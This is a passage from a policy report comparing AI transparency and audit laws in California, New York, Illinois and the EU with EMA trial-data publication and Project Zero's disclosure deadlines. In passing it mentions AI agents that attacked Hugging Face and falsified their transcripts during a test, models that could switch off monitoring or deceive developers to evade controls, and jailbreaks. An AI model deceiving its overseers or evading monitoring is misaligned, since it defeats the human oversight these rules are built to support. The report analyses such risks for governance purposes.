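These rules don't require any outside evaluation. *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a comparison of the three state laws by the law firm Latham & Watkins, calls the framework's section on third parties a "self-described policy commitment". Such a commitment can require little, as developers' existing safety policies show. Charnock and colleagues quote Anthropic and Google DeepMind as saying they use outside evaluations "as appropriate", and OpenAI as saying it uses them "when available and feasible".

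If an outside group tests a model, SB 53 does not clearly require the developer to name the group, publish its report or mention that the two disagreed. Suppose the group found that a model could switch off its monitoring, while the developer's own tests found no problem. The developer might summarize only its own tests and add that an outside group had examined the model for two weeks. SB 53 requires the developer to summarize the results of its official risk assessments, so whether this disclosure was enough would depend partly on whether the developer's framework treated the outside test as part of one.

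The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk offers some protection against summaries that report only the good results, since these could well mislead readers. But the ban exempts statements that a company makes in good faith and that are reasonable in the circumstances, and a company could say it honestly thought the evaluator's test was flawed.

According to a 2025 California Assembly analysis, an earlier version of the bill would have required annual third-party audits, starting in 2030 to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow. The legislature dropped this requirement before passing the law.

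California's SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. If one of the government's unpublished testing agreements forbids a company to reveal the results, the law may not require the company to summarize them for the public.

### Redactions and plain omissions

A developer may redact the documents it publishes under SB 53 when "necessary" to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The published version must describe what kind of information was redacted and why, "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". The developer must keep the redacted text for five years.

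These grounds are much narrower than those in OpenAI's testing contracts. They are also narrower in one respect than the ones Dario Amodei proposed a year later, which would protect anything commercially sensitive, perhaps including news of a failed safety test that could drive customers away. SB 53 doesn't list embarrassment, legal privilege or customer confidentiality as reasons for redaction, although other laws may protect the last two.

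Like the rule for sealing court records, SB 53's redaction rule has a short list of grounds, a test of necessity and a duty to explain. But the explanation can be much less detailed. The federal court in California required Anthropic to identify the injury that publishing each passage would cause and to explain why a smaller redaction would not work. Under SB 53, a note reading "details of a safeguard, removed for cybersecurity reasons" would probably be enough.

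A bigger weakness is that the duty to explain applies only to redactions. Most of what the public learns about a particular model comes from summaries, and a company that leaves a finding out of a summary has not redacted anything, so it doesn't have to tell readers that something is missing. A developer could therefore avoid the duty by writing a shorter summary. The rule works better for the framework, because the company has to publish the whole document and a cut will usually leave a visible gap.

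The rule also covers only what a developer publishes to comply with the law. METR itself published the report on the Hugging Face attack, so a rule like California's would not have limited what OpenAI could remove from it. SB 53 does not regulate contracts between developers and evaluators, so an NDA can still prevent an evaluator from publishing a finding that the developer could not legally redact from its own documents.

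### Reports that only the state receives

SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it "deploys" a model, which the law defines as making it available to a third party. Lending the model to an evaluator does not count. A model that stays inside the company therefore needs no transparency report, however dangerous it is. One example is the unreleased model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

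Large developers must assess the catastrophic risks of using models internally. They send summaries of these assessments to the California Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. The office may show the summaries only to staff who need to see them, and the public can't obtain them under the state's public records law.

Even the state may not learn much about internal use, because SB 53 doesn't specify what a company must disclose about it, as Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* They suggest telling the public in general terms what kinds of work the models do. More sensitive details, such as where a model fits into the training process and how much it does without human direction, could go to regulators or trusted outside evaluators. Some facts could also become public after a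 short delay.

This division is sensible, and it would sometimes require little more openness than companies already practice. OpenAI, for instance, has said its researchers used its Codex model to monitor and debug the training of new versions. But Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues concede that summaries can't remove every risk to a company's reputation. The division could also keep the public from learning that a company's models work for days with almost no supervision, one of the facts outsiders would most want to know.

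California also keeps reports of "critical safety incidents" out of the public record. A developer must report such an incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The legislature justified the secrecy by saying that publishing the reports could threaten public safety or interfere with the response. That reason is much weaker once the company has fixed the flaw, but the law sets no date for releasing the reports.

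Starting in January 2027, the office must send the legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymized, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The office may have to be vague to keep the companies anonymous. The report could show whether incidents are becoming more common, but probably not what went wrong in any of them.

It's also unclear how many incidents developers will have to report. Most categories require death, injury or enormous damage. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must show a materially greater risk of catastrophe and occur outside a test designed to provoke it. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face falsified their transcripts during a test of their hacking skills. That might qualify, because the test was not meant to provoke deception, but OpenAI could argue that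 small falsifications did not make a catastrophe more likely.

### New York's power to add requirements

New York legislators passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and the governor signed it that December after negotiating changes that became law in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The final law omits two provisions of the original bill. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports that the original would have let the state see developers' safety protocols without redactions and required an annual audit, with a redacted report for the public.

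The amended text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), closely follows California's law and has almost the same redaction rule, including the duty to justify redactions and keep the full text for five years. As in California, a transparency report must state how far third-party evaluators were involved. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, but the public has no right to see that incident report.

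New York requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic in their frameworks, a small difference from California, where they only have to describe how they "approach" it. A New York official could therefore object more easily to a framework that promised to use outside evaluators "as appropriate" without giving details.

A more important difference is that New York is creating an office in its Department of Financial Services to run the program, and the act lets this office consider further reporting and publication requirements. The act's examples include information about what happened after an incident. This power seems broad enough to require developers to publish their evaluators' conclusions, or at least to state whether an evaluator disagreed with the company. The office might also be able to require unredacted copies of some documents, though a developer could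 argue that the legislature deliberately removed that requirement.

A separate bill in the New York State Senate would bring back part of the audit. Each large developer would have to hire a third party every year to check whether it was following its own framework.

### The Illinois audit report

Illinois is the first state to require an audit. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result.

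The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law's rules on frameworks, transparency reports, risk summaries and misleading statements, but does not test how dangerous a model is. A developer whose framework contains very few commitments can meet them all and get a good audit report. The report will be more useful when the framework contains specific commitments, such as testing a safeguard before every release, because the auditor can check whether the developer kept them.

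Auditors can see everything they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of the company's published documents. But the company may stop them from taking notes or copying files, require them to work on its premises, and bind them to confidentiality. Their report must describe any important failure to comply and the reason for it, recommend improvements, and assess the company's internal controls. It must also explain their methods, the kind of information they saw, and any conflicts of interest.

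Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a redacted copy and a "high-level summary" of the findings. The grounds for redaction are the same as in California. SB 315 mentions "confidential business information" as a reason for restricting what auditors can copy or take away, but not for redacting published documents. That suggests the legislature meant to give companies more power to control how auditors handle information than to hide it from the public. A company therefore could not properly redact an auditor's finding that it had skipped a promised test just because the finding was bad for business.

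State officials also receive only the redacted report, which the company must send to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. If they ask for access to the audit report, the company can still redact it on the same grounds. Yet SB 315 exempts any unredacted audit reports that officials hold from the state's freedom of information law, so the legislature seems to have expected the state to obtain some. The attorney general could presumably demand a full copy in an investigation or lawsuit, but would need a reason to start one.

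The audit provides a check on redactions that the other two states lack. The auditor must check compliance with the rule limiting redactions and can read the full documents, so the auditor could report that a company had removed a passage from its framework without a valid reason. But the company also redacts the audit report, and nobody has to review those cuts before publication. The next year's auditor could still look at them, which gives the company some reason to be careful.

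How well this works will depend on the auditors. The company chooses its auditor and can replace it the next year, so an auditor who wants to keep the job may hesitate to criticize redactions. Latham & Watkins expect few firms to qualify at first, because financial auditors often lack knowledge of AI safety and safety researchers often lack experience of formal audits. A shortage could make auditors more independent, since a company that dismissed one might struggle to find another. But the few qualified firms could also end up competing for the same few clients.

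### The EU's confidential model reports

The EU's AI Act relies much more on a regulator. Developers that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe have to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains in more detail how they can do this. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only its chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the act.

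The code comes closer than California's law to requiring outside evaluation. Its signatories promise to ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their models (quoted in Charnock et al.). A company can skip this step if its model is as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if the company looked for qualified evaluators early enough and could not find any.

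When a company puts a model on the market, it has to give the AI Office a detailed report on the model's risks and safeguards. According to the passage that Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues quote, the report must also cover how the model has been used to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. The AI Office receives the report without redactions, except those that national security law requires. In Illinois, by contrast, officials and the public get the same redacted audit report.

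The company also has to include any available reports from outside evaluators, or links to them, as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow. If it used no outside evaluators, it must explain why. The evaluators are supposed to keep control over publication. These limits make sense when an evaluator wants to protect its own methods, but less sense when the company wrote the NDA, because it could waive it. When an NDA limits what the company provides, the AI Office can ask for more information or appoint independent experts to test the model.

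The public is entitled to much less. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only to the extent necessary to assess or reduce serious risks. They can remove anything that would make their safeguards less effective, along with "sensitive commercial information", which covers more than trade secrets. The code does not require them to mark or explain each cut, so European readers may know less than Californian readers about what was removed.

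Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and others involved in applying the act to respect the confidentiality of the information they receive, and in particular to protect trade secrets and other confidential business information. They may request only the data they strictly need and must keep it secure.

The article has some useful exceptions. It refers to a provision in EU trade secrets law that protects people who reveal a secret to expose wrongdoing, if they act in the general public interest. It also preserves officials' powers to issue warnings, so the Commission could warn people of a danger revealed in a model report without publishing the report. But the public would depend on officials deciding to do so, because no rule opens model reports to the public after a certain time.

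### Who checks a claimed trade secret

The table applies the same five questions to the four sets of rules.

| Question | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides what stays secret? | The developer for its own documents, while the law closes incident and internal-use reports | Much the same as California | The developer, even for the auditor's report | The developer for published summaries, and officials for the reports they hold |
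| On what grounds? | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security or another law | The same as California | The same as California | Protecting safeguards and sensitive commercial information |
| Who has to justify the secrecy? | The developer, in the published document | The developer, in the published document | The developer, and the auditor can check its reasons | The developer, if the AI Office asks |
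| Can readers see that something is missing? | Yes for redactions, but not for findings left out of a summary | The same as California | The same as California, but the audit may reveal more | Not necessarily |
| Does the secrecy end, and can anyone challenge it? | No end date, and only the attorney general can sue for penalties | No end date, and only the attorney general can sue | No end date, and only the attorney general can sue | No end date, but people can ask the Commission for documents and appeal a refusal |

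In all four places, a developer can publish a redacted document without anyone outside the company first agreeing that the missing text is a trade secret. The European AI Office is in the best position to notice an unjustified cut, because it has the full report to compare with the public summary. But it doesn't have to approve the summary, and "sensitive commercial information" is vague enough that the office might find many cuts hard to dispute.

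In the American states, an attorney general who suspects that a company has redacted too much could argue that the published document does not comply with the law. But it's difficult to suspect a particular redaction without having read the text it hides. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation makes a similar objection to California's law as a whole in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025). It says that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and will have to depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions. A safety employee who knew that a company was using "trade secret" as an excuse could report it under the law's whistleblower rules.

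An outsider has even fewer options. A journalist who doubts a company's explanation for a redaction can complain to the attorney general, but can't make the attorney general act. The New York and Illinois acts rule out private lawsuits over violations, and in California only the attorney general can seek a penalty. The Center for Auto Safety could ask a judge to unseal Chrysler's documents and appeal when the judge refused, but these laws give nobody a similar right to challenge a redaction in an AI developer's framework or audit report.

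In Europe, people can ask the Commission for a model report under general access-to-documents rules. The Commission can withhold the report to protect a company's commercial interests, unless an overriding public interest requires disclosure. The requester can challenge a refusal in court, but might find it hard to show such an interest without knowing what the report contains.

Requiring an official to approve every redaction in advance could delay a developer's warning, and a small state office may not have the expertise to decide whether a detail about model training is valuable. A government archive of unredacted documents would also attract hackers and foreign spies. These objections are weaker against later checks of a few documents. California already makes developers keep the redacted text for five years, so an official could read a sample at the company's offices without the state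 storing anything.

*Frontier Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) describes a bill in Congress under which a federal official would license and supervise independent verifiers. The largest developers would have to let a verifier continuously assess their safety practices, with access to unredacted material. A verifier that needed a government license might worry less about pleasing the company. But a verifier's access wouldn't by itself show the public what the company had redacted, and the bill would still need a clear rule on what the verifier could publish.

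### Enforcement so far

California's attorney general has been able to seek penalties since January 2026. A large developer can face up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company big enough to qualify. A single penalty is therefore unlikely to deter a company that badly wants to hide something, though a public finding that it had broken the law might.

In response to the law, Anthropic published its framework in December 2025, shortly before the deadline, and said that developers should be transparent about how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Outsiders can easily check that a framework exists, but it is much harder for them to judge whether the company has left out something that readers need.

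In *Trust but Verify* (November 2026), Singer, Ziosi and colleagues reviewed how California should put SB 53 into practice. They describe the law as trusting companies to design their own safety measures while giving public bodies the power to verify the companies' claims. For redactions, the statute's trust in companies is much more apparent than its means of verification. The review's summary mentions no penalty and no dispute over a redaction in the law's first year. According to the summary, California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

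Singer and colleagues think the choices California makes now will shape how it manages AI risks for years. One of those choices is how detailed a framework has to be. If officials accept general statements about "appropriate" outside testing in the first frameworks, companies will have little reason to be more specific later. One contributor has since joined the state's Office of Emergency Services and another has joined Anthropic, which the state regulates, so both will now help answer the questions they studied.

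In Europe, the obligations on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not fine their developers until August 2, 2026. It can now fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a large developer, 3% would far exceed any single penalty under the American laws.

New York and Illinois will be able to fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Companies in Illinois could face a penalty for not hiring an auditor, but the first audits are more than a year away.

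The federal government could weaken the state laws before then. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that President Trump signed an order in December 2025 directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome" national standard. SB 315 already lets a developer comply with a federal standard instead, if Illinois officials decide it is close enough to the state's own rules. The federal standard must require similar independent audits, but SB 315 does not specifically say it must make companies publish the audit reports.

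## Publication rules for drug trial reports and software vulnerabilities

European drug companies have less freedom to redact their documents than AI developers do. Before publishing a company's trial reports, the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates new medicines for the EU, checks every passage the company wants to hide for commercial reasons. Software security researchers follow a simpler rule. They give a company a fixed period to repair a flaw, then publish the details even if the company says this would harm its interests.

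### How drug companies ask for redactions

A company that wants to sell a new medicine throughout the EU has to send its clinical trial results to the European Medicines Agency (EMA). Since October 2016, EMA has published much of this material under Policy 0070, whether the application is approved, refused or withdrawn. According to EMA's *Clinical data publication*, the public gets the full study reports, the company's summaries, the trial protocols and the statistical methods. By contrast, Transluce cannot publish anything about the models that OpenAI keeps for internal use.

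EMA first sends the company a list of the documents it expects to publish, and the company has 14 days to object. The company then submits copies with its proposed redactions marked and a table justifying each one. Information counts as commercially confidential only if it isn't already public and its release may undermine the company's legitimate economic interest. EMA starts from the position that trial data generally do not meet this definition. In *Transparency*, a set of slides for industry, Quigley (2023) told companies to explain precisely how disclosure would harm them and not to black out entire paragraphs or pages.

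EMA's staff accept or reject each redaction the company proposes, the company corrects its documents, and EMA publishes them. A black box with a red label marks each commercial redaction. If the company still disagrees, it can ask an EU court to stop the release. While the court considers the request, EMA publishes the report with the disputed passages hidden, so the rest isn't delayed, according to EMA's *Clinical Data Publication (CDP) Questions and Answers (Q&As)* (2025).

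Readers can see where the company cut something but not why, because EMA does not publish its decisions on redactions and tells companies to leave their justification tables out of the final package. California's SB 53 handles this better by requiring developers to describe their reasons for redactions in the published document.

### How much EMA let them hide

In the policy's first year, EMA published about 1.3 million pages on 50 medicines. Companies proposed 454 commercial redactions and EMA accepted 24% of them, according to EMA's *Clinical data publication (Policy 0070) report Oct 2016-Oct 2017* (2018). Only 134 pages, or 0.01% of the total, contained a commercial redaction. The American judges in Engstrom's study granted 96% of sealing requests in full. Sealing a filing is not the same as redacting a sentence, but the gap is so large that much of it probably comes from EMA having staff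 whose job is to read and question each proposal.

EMA most often rejected a redaction because the company had not justified it well enough. The second most common reason was that the information was already public, which suggests that many companies hadn't checked. EMA also cited the public interest 57 times. The redactions it accepted were mostly about how companies make and test their products:

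| Information that EMA let companies hide | Accepted redactions |
|---|---|
| The exact composition of a product | 39 |
| Details of laboratory methods | 24 |
| Plans for future development | 18 |
| Contracts with suppliers | 11 |
| The manufacturing process | 6 |
| Payments to trial volunteers | 5 |
| Criteria for comparing how different formulations dissolve | 4 |
| The number of patients using a drug in each country | 2 |

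Companies asked to redact even less during the pandemic. EMA published 46 sets of documents on Covid-19 products in 2022. Companies proposed redacting commercial information in seven of them, and EMA accepted some of those redactions in three of the seven.

The figure of 0.01% excludes redactions that protect patients' privacy, which were much more extensive. Study reports contain case narratives, short accounts of what happened to individual patients, such as those who had a serious side effect. In 27 of the first 54 sets of documents, companies blacked out these narratives completely. EMA comments on how a company protects patients' identities but does not formally approve its approach. The French drug journal *Prescrire* complained that companies had sometimes blacked out as much as 90% of a document, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Report Admonishes EMA Efforts to Reform Trial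 Transparency*.

EMA now says a company can't redact whole narratives by default and must justify any exception. An AI evaluator could run into the same problem if a developer has to defend its trade secrets line by line but can remove anything that might identify a user. The developer may then label much of its agents' logs as personal data to avoid disclosing them.

Checking so many pages also takes time and staff. In July 2016, EMA started work on medicines its experts had assessed in September 2015. Its move from London to Amsterdam later forced it to cut back, and it then suspended publication for everything except Covid-19 products. It resumed with new active substances assessed from September 2023 and widened the policy again in May 2025. A regulator that checked AI reports this way would need enough staff to keep up, because a report loses much of its value once the developer has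 replaced the model.

### PTC Therapeutics v EMA

People can also ask EMA for a particular document under the EU's general access rules, the same rules they could use to request an AI developer's report from the European Commission. A competitor of PTC Therapeutics used them to request the company's trial report on Translarna, a drug for a very rare disease. In November 2015, EMA decided to release the report with some passages redacted, and PTC sued.

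PTC argued that a "general presumption of confidentiality" should cover the whole report. EU institutions can sometimes use such a presumption to refuse an entire category of documents without examining each one. PTC would then not have had to explain what was sensitive about any particular page. The General Court (2018) rejected the argument. PTC appealed to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, and won the support of Advocate General Hogan, who advised the judges. Kelly and Ewert (2019), in *Clinical Trial Data Are Presumptively Confidential, Opines EU Advocate General*, reported that Hogan wanted the court to treat trial data as confidential unless someone showed otherwise.

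The court disagreed with Hogan in January 2020. According to its press release, *The Court confirms the right of access to documents* (CJEU, 2020), the agency that holds a document may apply a general presumption, but it can always examine the document instead, as EMA had done.

PTC therefore had to prove harm. The court held that a company must explain how disclosure could "specifically and actually" undermine its commercial interests. The company must identify the passages it wants withheld and describe the nature, purpose and scope of the data in them, so that a court can understand how a competitor might misuse the information. A general claim that someone could misuse it is not enough. The company must also provide all this before the agency makes its decision. PTC had not done so, and the court would not consider witness statements submitted afterward.

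That test is stricter than the Ontario judge's, under which OpenAI did not have to explain exactly how a competitor would exploit each passage. But the ruling protects agencies that want to disclose reports without forcing other agencies to do so. The Commission could still try to argue that AI developers' reports belong to a category it may presume confidential.

### What the companies objected to

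Drug companies' main fear is that competitors will study their reports, and some competitors do. When the European Medicines Agency surveyed visitors to its website in 2017, 62% of the 131 respondents worked in or for the pharmaceutical industry. Some said they were monitoring other companies.

Drug companies have some protection against competitors using their published trial data. For several years after a new medicine is approved, data exclusivity prevents makers of generic copies from relying on that data to get their own products approved. Patents often last longer. An AI developer usually has no comparable protection for a training method and depends on keeping it secret. That supports letting AI developers redact more of their methods than drug companies can, but not more of their test results.

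More worryingly, Citeline's *Protecting CCI And Partnership Submissions For EMA’s Clinical Data Publication Policy* reported a senior Janssen official's advice to drug companies that the safest way to keep information out of EMA's publications was to leave it out of their reports. AI developers can likewise leave a finding out of a summary. Leaving things out is harder for a drug company, because it must use its reports to convince EMA's scientists that the drug works and is safe. It must also declare that the published reports are the ones it submitted for that review. An AI developer doesn't have to use its transparency report to convince a regulator of anything before the model goes on sale.

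### The 90-day rule for software flaws

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker break into a system or make it misbehave. Researchers who find one usually follow a practice called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. They privately tell the vendor (the company or project responsible for the software) and give it a chance to release a fix, or patch, before they publish the details. In the traditional version, the vendor decides how long the researchers must wait to publish.

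Google Project Zero (2019), the company's team for finding flaws in widely used software, reports that Google's researchers worked this way for more than a decade and were unhappy with the results. Many patches took over six months, and some never came. Attackers were finding many of the same flaws in the meantime, so Project Zero set its own deadline.

Google Project Zero's 90+30 policy gives a vendor 90 days to release a patch for a reported flaw. If the vendor meets the deadline, the team publishes the details 30 days after the patch, so that users have time to install it. Otherwise, the team publishes at the end of the 90 days, though a vendor that promises a patch within the following two weeks can get a short extension. If attackers are already using the flaw, the vendor has seven days to release a patch.

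A fixed deadline lets Project Zero balance speed against safety once, when it chooses the number of days, instead of weighing each vendor's interests against the public's. The team can't easily tell whether a vendor needs another two months, and the vendor can always find a reason to ask, so the same rule applies to everyone. A vendor can't avoid publication by claiming that the details are commercially sensitive or by refusing to fix the flaw. If it refuses, the team publishes the details along with its assessment of the vendor's answer.

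The policy was controversial at first. Project Zero published flaws in Apple and Microsoft products that the companies had failed to fix in time, and in February 2015 it added the two-week extension (MacRumors, *Google Relaxes Project Zero Bug Disclosure Policy*, 2015). From then until July 2025, vendors fixed about 85% of the flaws within 90 days and another 12% during the extension. The team published 60 of 1,927 flaws without a patch. It says one vendor's response time fell by 40% over seven years. These are Google's own figures, and vendors may have become faster for other reasons too, but the team remembers vendors doing much worse before the policy.

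### Announcing that a flaw exists

In July 2025, Project Zero began telling the public about each flaw within about a week of reporting it to the vendor. The announcement gives the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the deadline, but no technical details. Willis (2025) explained that the team wanted to help companies that build products from other companies' parts. A chipmaker may have a patch ready long before the phone makers that use its chips include it in an update, and phone owners remain exposed until then.

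The announcements also make delays visible. By November 3, the deadline had passed for 46 flaws on Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*, a public list of flaws reported in 2026. Vendors had fixed 37 of them within 90 days and three more within 101 days. Six remained unfixed, five of them in Android or Google's own Pixel phones. Vendors had fixed 57 flaws on the list by then, including some whose deadlines had not yet passed, but for 46 of those 57 the team could not say when a patch first reached a user's device.

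An AI evaluator could similarly announce that it had reported a serious flaw in a named company's monitoring and would release the details on a set date.

### Flaws that nobody can fix in time

Ninety days is not always enough to fix a flaw. By July 2025, Project Zero had made ten exceptions in about 2,100 cases. The longest gave vendors 216 days to deal with Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in the design of computer processors. Replacing chips in laptops that people already own is harder than sending out new software. Schoen (2022) reported that vendors declined to fix 14 of the 376 flaws the team had sent them over three years.

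Critics object that publishing an unfixed flaw helps attackers. Project Zero replies that it usually publishes only one part of what an attack requires, and that anyone skilled enough to build a working attack from it could probably find another way in. Patches also tend to arrive soon after a missed deadline. But Project Zero's argument depended on attacks requiring a lot of skill and time, and AI has reduced both.

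In 2026, Linux developers agreed to keep a flaw secret for five days while they prepared patches. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* reports that other people independently found the same kind of flaw and published it within hours, and that attackers were using it within a day. Schneier's *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (2026) quotes a developer whose AI agents found a flaw from only a rough idea of what it was about. Project Zero's announcements may reveal less than that, but an agent can still learn where to look from an entry such as "Image Codecs".

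Some developers have concluded that keeping flaws found with AI secret is now pointless. When a colleague was tempted to assume that anyone else could find such flaws just as easily, Coopersmith (2026) replied in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that the developers of the Linux kernel and several internet name servers apparently held similar views. In the same discussion, Holt (2026) objected that attackers might never look at a small project unless someone published its flaws. Holt did not expect 90 days, but wanted at least a few days to test a patch. Both arguments favor shorter deadlines, and neither supports letting the vendor decide.

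### Which rule suits which AI finding

The two practices answer the five questions in different ways.

| Question | EMA's trial reports | Project Zero's flaw reports |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides what stays secret? | EMA for commercial information, though a company can go to court | Project Zero, under a rule it publishes in advance |
| On what grounds? | Harm to a company's economic interests, or patients' privacy | Time to write and install a patch |
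| Who has to justify the secrecy? | The company, for each redaction | Nobody for the first 90 days, and then a vendor that wants an extension |
| Can readers see that something is missing? | Yes, but they can't read the reasons | Yes, since the 2025 announcements |
| Does the secrecy end, and can anyone challenge it? | Most redactions have no end date, but people can request the document and appeal a refusal | It ends at the deadline, with rare exceptions |

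A deadline works well for an AI flaw that the developer can repair. The bug that left some of Anthropic's agents unmonitored was much like a software vulnerability. Once a developer has fixed such a bug, an evaluator has little reason to keep it secret. The extra 30 days may be unnecessary for a model that runs on the developer's own servers, because every user gets the fix at once. But if people have downloaded the model, the developer can't repair their copies, whatever the deadline.

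The rules for software vulnerabilities suit jailbreaks less well. A developer can block a particular jailbreak, but the UK's AI Security Institute found others in every system it tested. Attackers can also use a published jailbreak immediately, while most of Project Zero's reports would take extra work to exploit. If a jailbreak produced help with biological weapons and the developer had not blocked it by the deadline, the evaluator could announce that the safeguard had failed without publishing the jailbreak's wording.

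A lasting capability needs a different rule. If a model can guide an amateur through dangerous laboratory work, the developer can add safeguards, but the underlying ability will still be there after 90 days, so waiting would not make the result safer to publish. The capability is more like a drug's side effect, which matters for as long as people take the drug. EMA's approach suits it better. The evaluator could publish the score, and the developer or evaluator could ask to withhold specific details, such as the test questions or the model's most dangerous answers. EMA accepts similar redactions for laboratory methods.

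Trial reports are also the better comparison for weak safety practices, such as OpenAI's slow response to the early signs of trouble before the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI could have rewritten its procedures within 90 days, but outsiders would have struggled to tell whether the new ones worked. They would also still have wanted to know what the staff had done, because that affects how far they should trust the company next time. A company could reasonably ask for a few weeks to respond to such a finding, but not for secrecy until it had fixed the problem.

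An evaluator inside an AI company would struggle to impose either rule. Every drug company complied with EMA's policy in its first year, and each needed EMA's approval to sell its medicines across the EU. Project Zero can set deadlines because it mostly studies products it can get without the vendor's permission, whereas an embedded evaluator needs the developer's permission even to see the system.

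## Whether publishing evaluations changes what AI companies do

Disclosure rules are based on the assumption that the public benefits from published evaluations of AI models. The most obvious benefit would be safer models, because a company might fix a flaw faster once everyone knew about it. Researchers have begun to check whether companies do this, and so far they have found little public evidence that they do.

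### How companies responded to 179 serious findings

In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 study from Harvard's Belfer Center, Stephen Casper and three co-authors looked for company responses to published evaluations. They collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations had published between March 2023 and August 2026, containing 1,120 separate findings about frontier models. From these they picked out 211 adverse findings that came from empirical work, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and might point to a credible hazard under developers' own safety frameworks.

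The researchers rated 179 findings as significant risks and checked whether each had led to a specific fix, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access. A fix counted only if it was proportionate to the risk and the company had publicly linked it to the finding. Only 25 findings had led to such a fix, leaving 154 (86%) without one. Policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one of those cases involved binding action.

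Companies may have taken seriously some of the 86% of warnings that the study counted as getting no response. A company might have fixed a flaw quietly, built the fix into its next model without crediting anyone, or decided after its own tests that the evaluator was wrong. The figure also depends on which fixes the researchers considered proportionate. Casper has co-written two papers calling for more outside scrutiny, *Frontier AI Auditing* and *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, so it would be useful for a team with different views to repeat the count.

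The study also can't show what effect publication had, because every finding in it was public. To measure that effect, researchers would have to compare these findings with similar ones that evaluators reported only to the company, and outsiders can't see those private findings.

Software flaws are much easier to follow up on. Google's Project Zero can count how many flaws vendors fix by its deadline, because a vendor normally has to release a patch. An AI company can change a model on its own servers without releasing anything for outsiders to examine. If a law required companies to publish evaluations but not to say what they did about the findings, readers would have the same problem as the Belfer researchers.

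Companies do react to some bad news. Charnock and colleagues report that after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI said it had temporarily slowed model development, which greatly hurt its research. But a break-in at another company is much harder to ignore than a worrying test result.

### The quality of public reporting

Publication puts little pressure on a company if readers can't tell what the evaluator did. Brundage and colleagues reviewed outside testing as of December 2025 and found public reporting "sparse and inconsistent". Some system cards mentioned outside evaluators only vaguely or did not name them, so readers could not ask the evaluators for more information. Many cards left out details of the evaluators' methods. Companies also often updated their systems without letting evaluators test them again, so a published result could be out of date.

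*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and found that 68% were internal. The same outside groups kept appearing, and some had received funding from a developer they helped evaluate. The study could not count tests that the system cards left out.

Chinese developers publish very little about safety tests. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released since 2021 and could match published safety results to only 31. Only nine models had results by launch. The companies may have run other tests privately.

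The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index also found large differences between companies. Its reviewers gave Anthropic a B+ for information sharing, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B-, and the other six companies a D+ or lower. The same three companies had the best risk assessment grades, all C+. This might be because openness encourages careful testing or because careful companies have less to hide. The information-sharing grade also covers subjects such as a company's positions on AI laws, so it is only a rough guide to how well the company reports outside tests.

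Whether reporting has declined is harder to say. Brundage and colleagues describe only one point in time. In the index, four companies' overall grades had fallen since the previous edition and only Meta's had risen, but those grades cover much more than reporting.

The index does show that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger thresholds. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, had already expressed doubt that test results would do much to change companies' safeguards or release decisions.

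### Cotra's argument for open evidence

Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack for METR, thinks evaluators should publish their evidence as well as their conclusions. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) presents Cotra's personal views, not METR's, and focuses on loss of control, the danger that AI systems will escape or overpower the people meant to control them.

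Cotra argues that AI safety evaluation is too young a field for anyone to rely on an evaluator's private verdict. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but they may have trained their models to do well on those tests. It's also hard to rule out a disaster even within the next few months, because AI systems that help build their successors might suddenly speed up progress a great deal.

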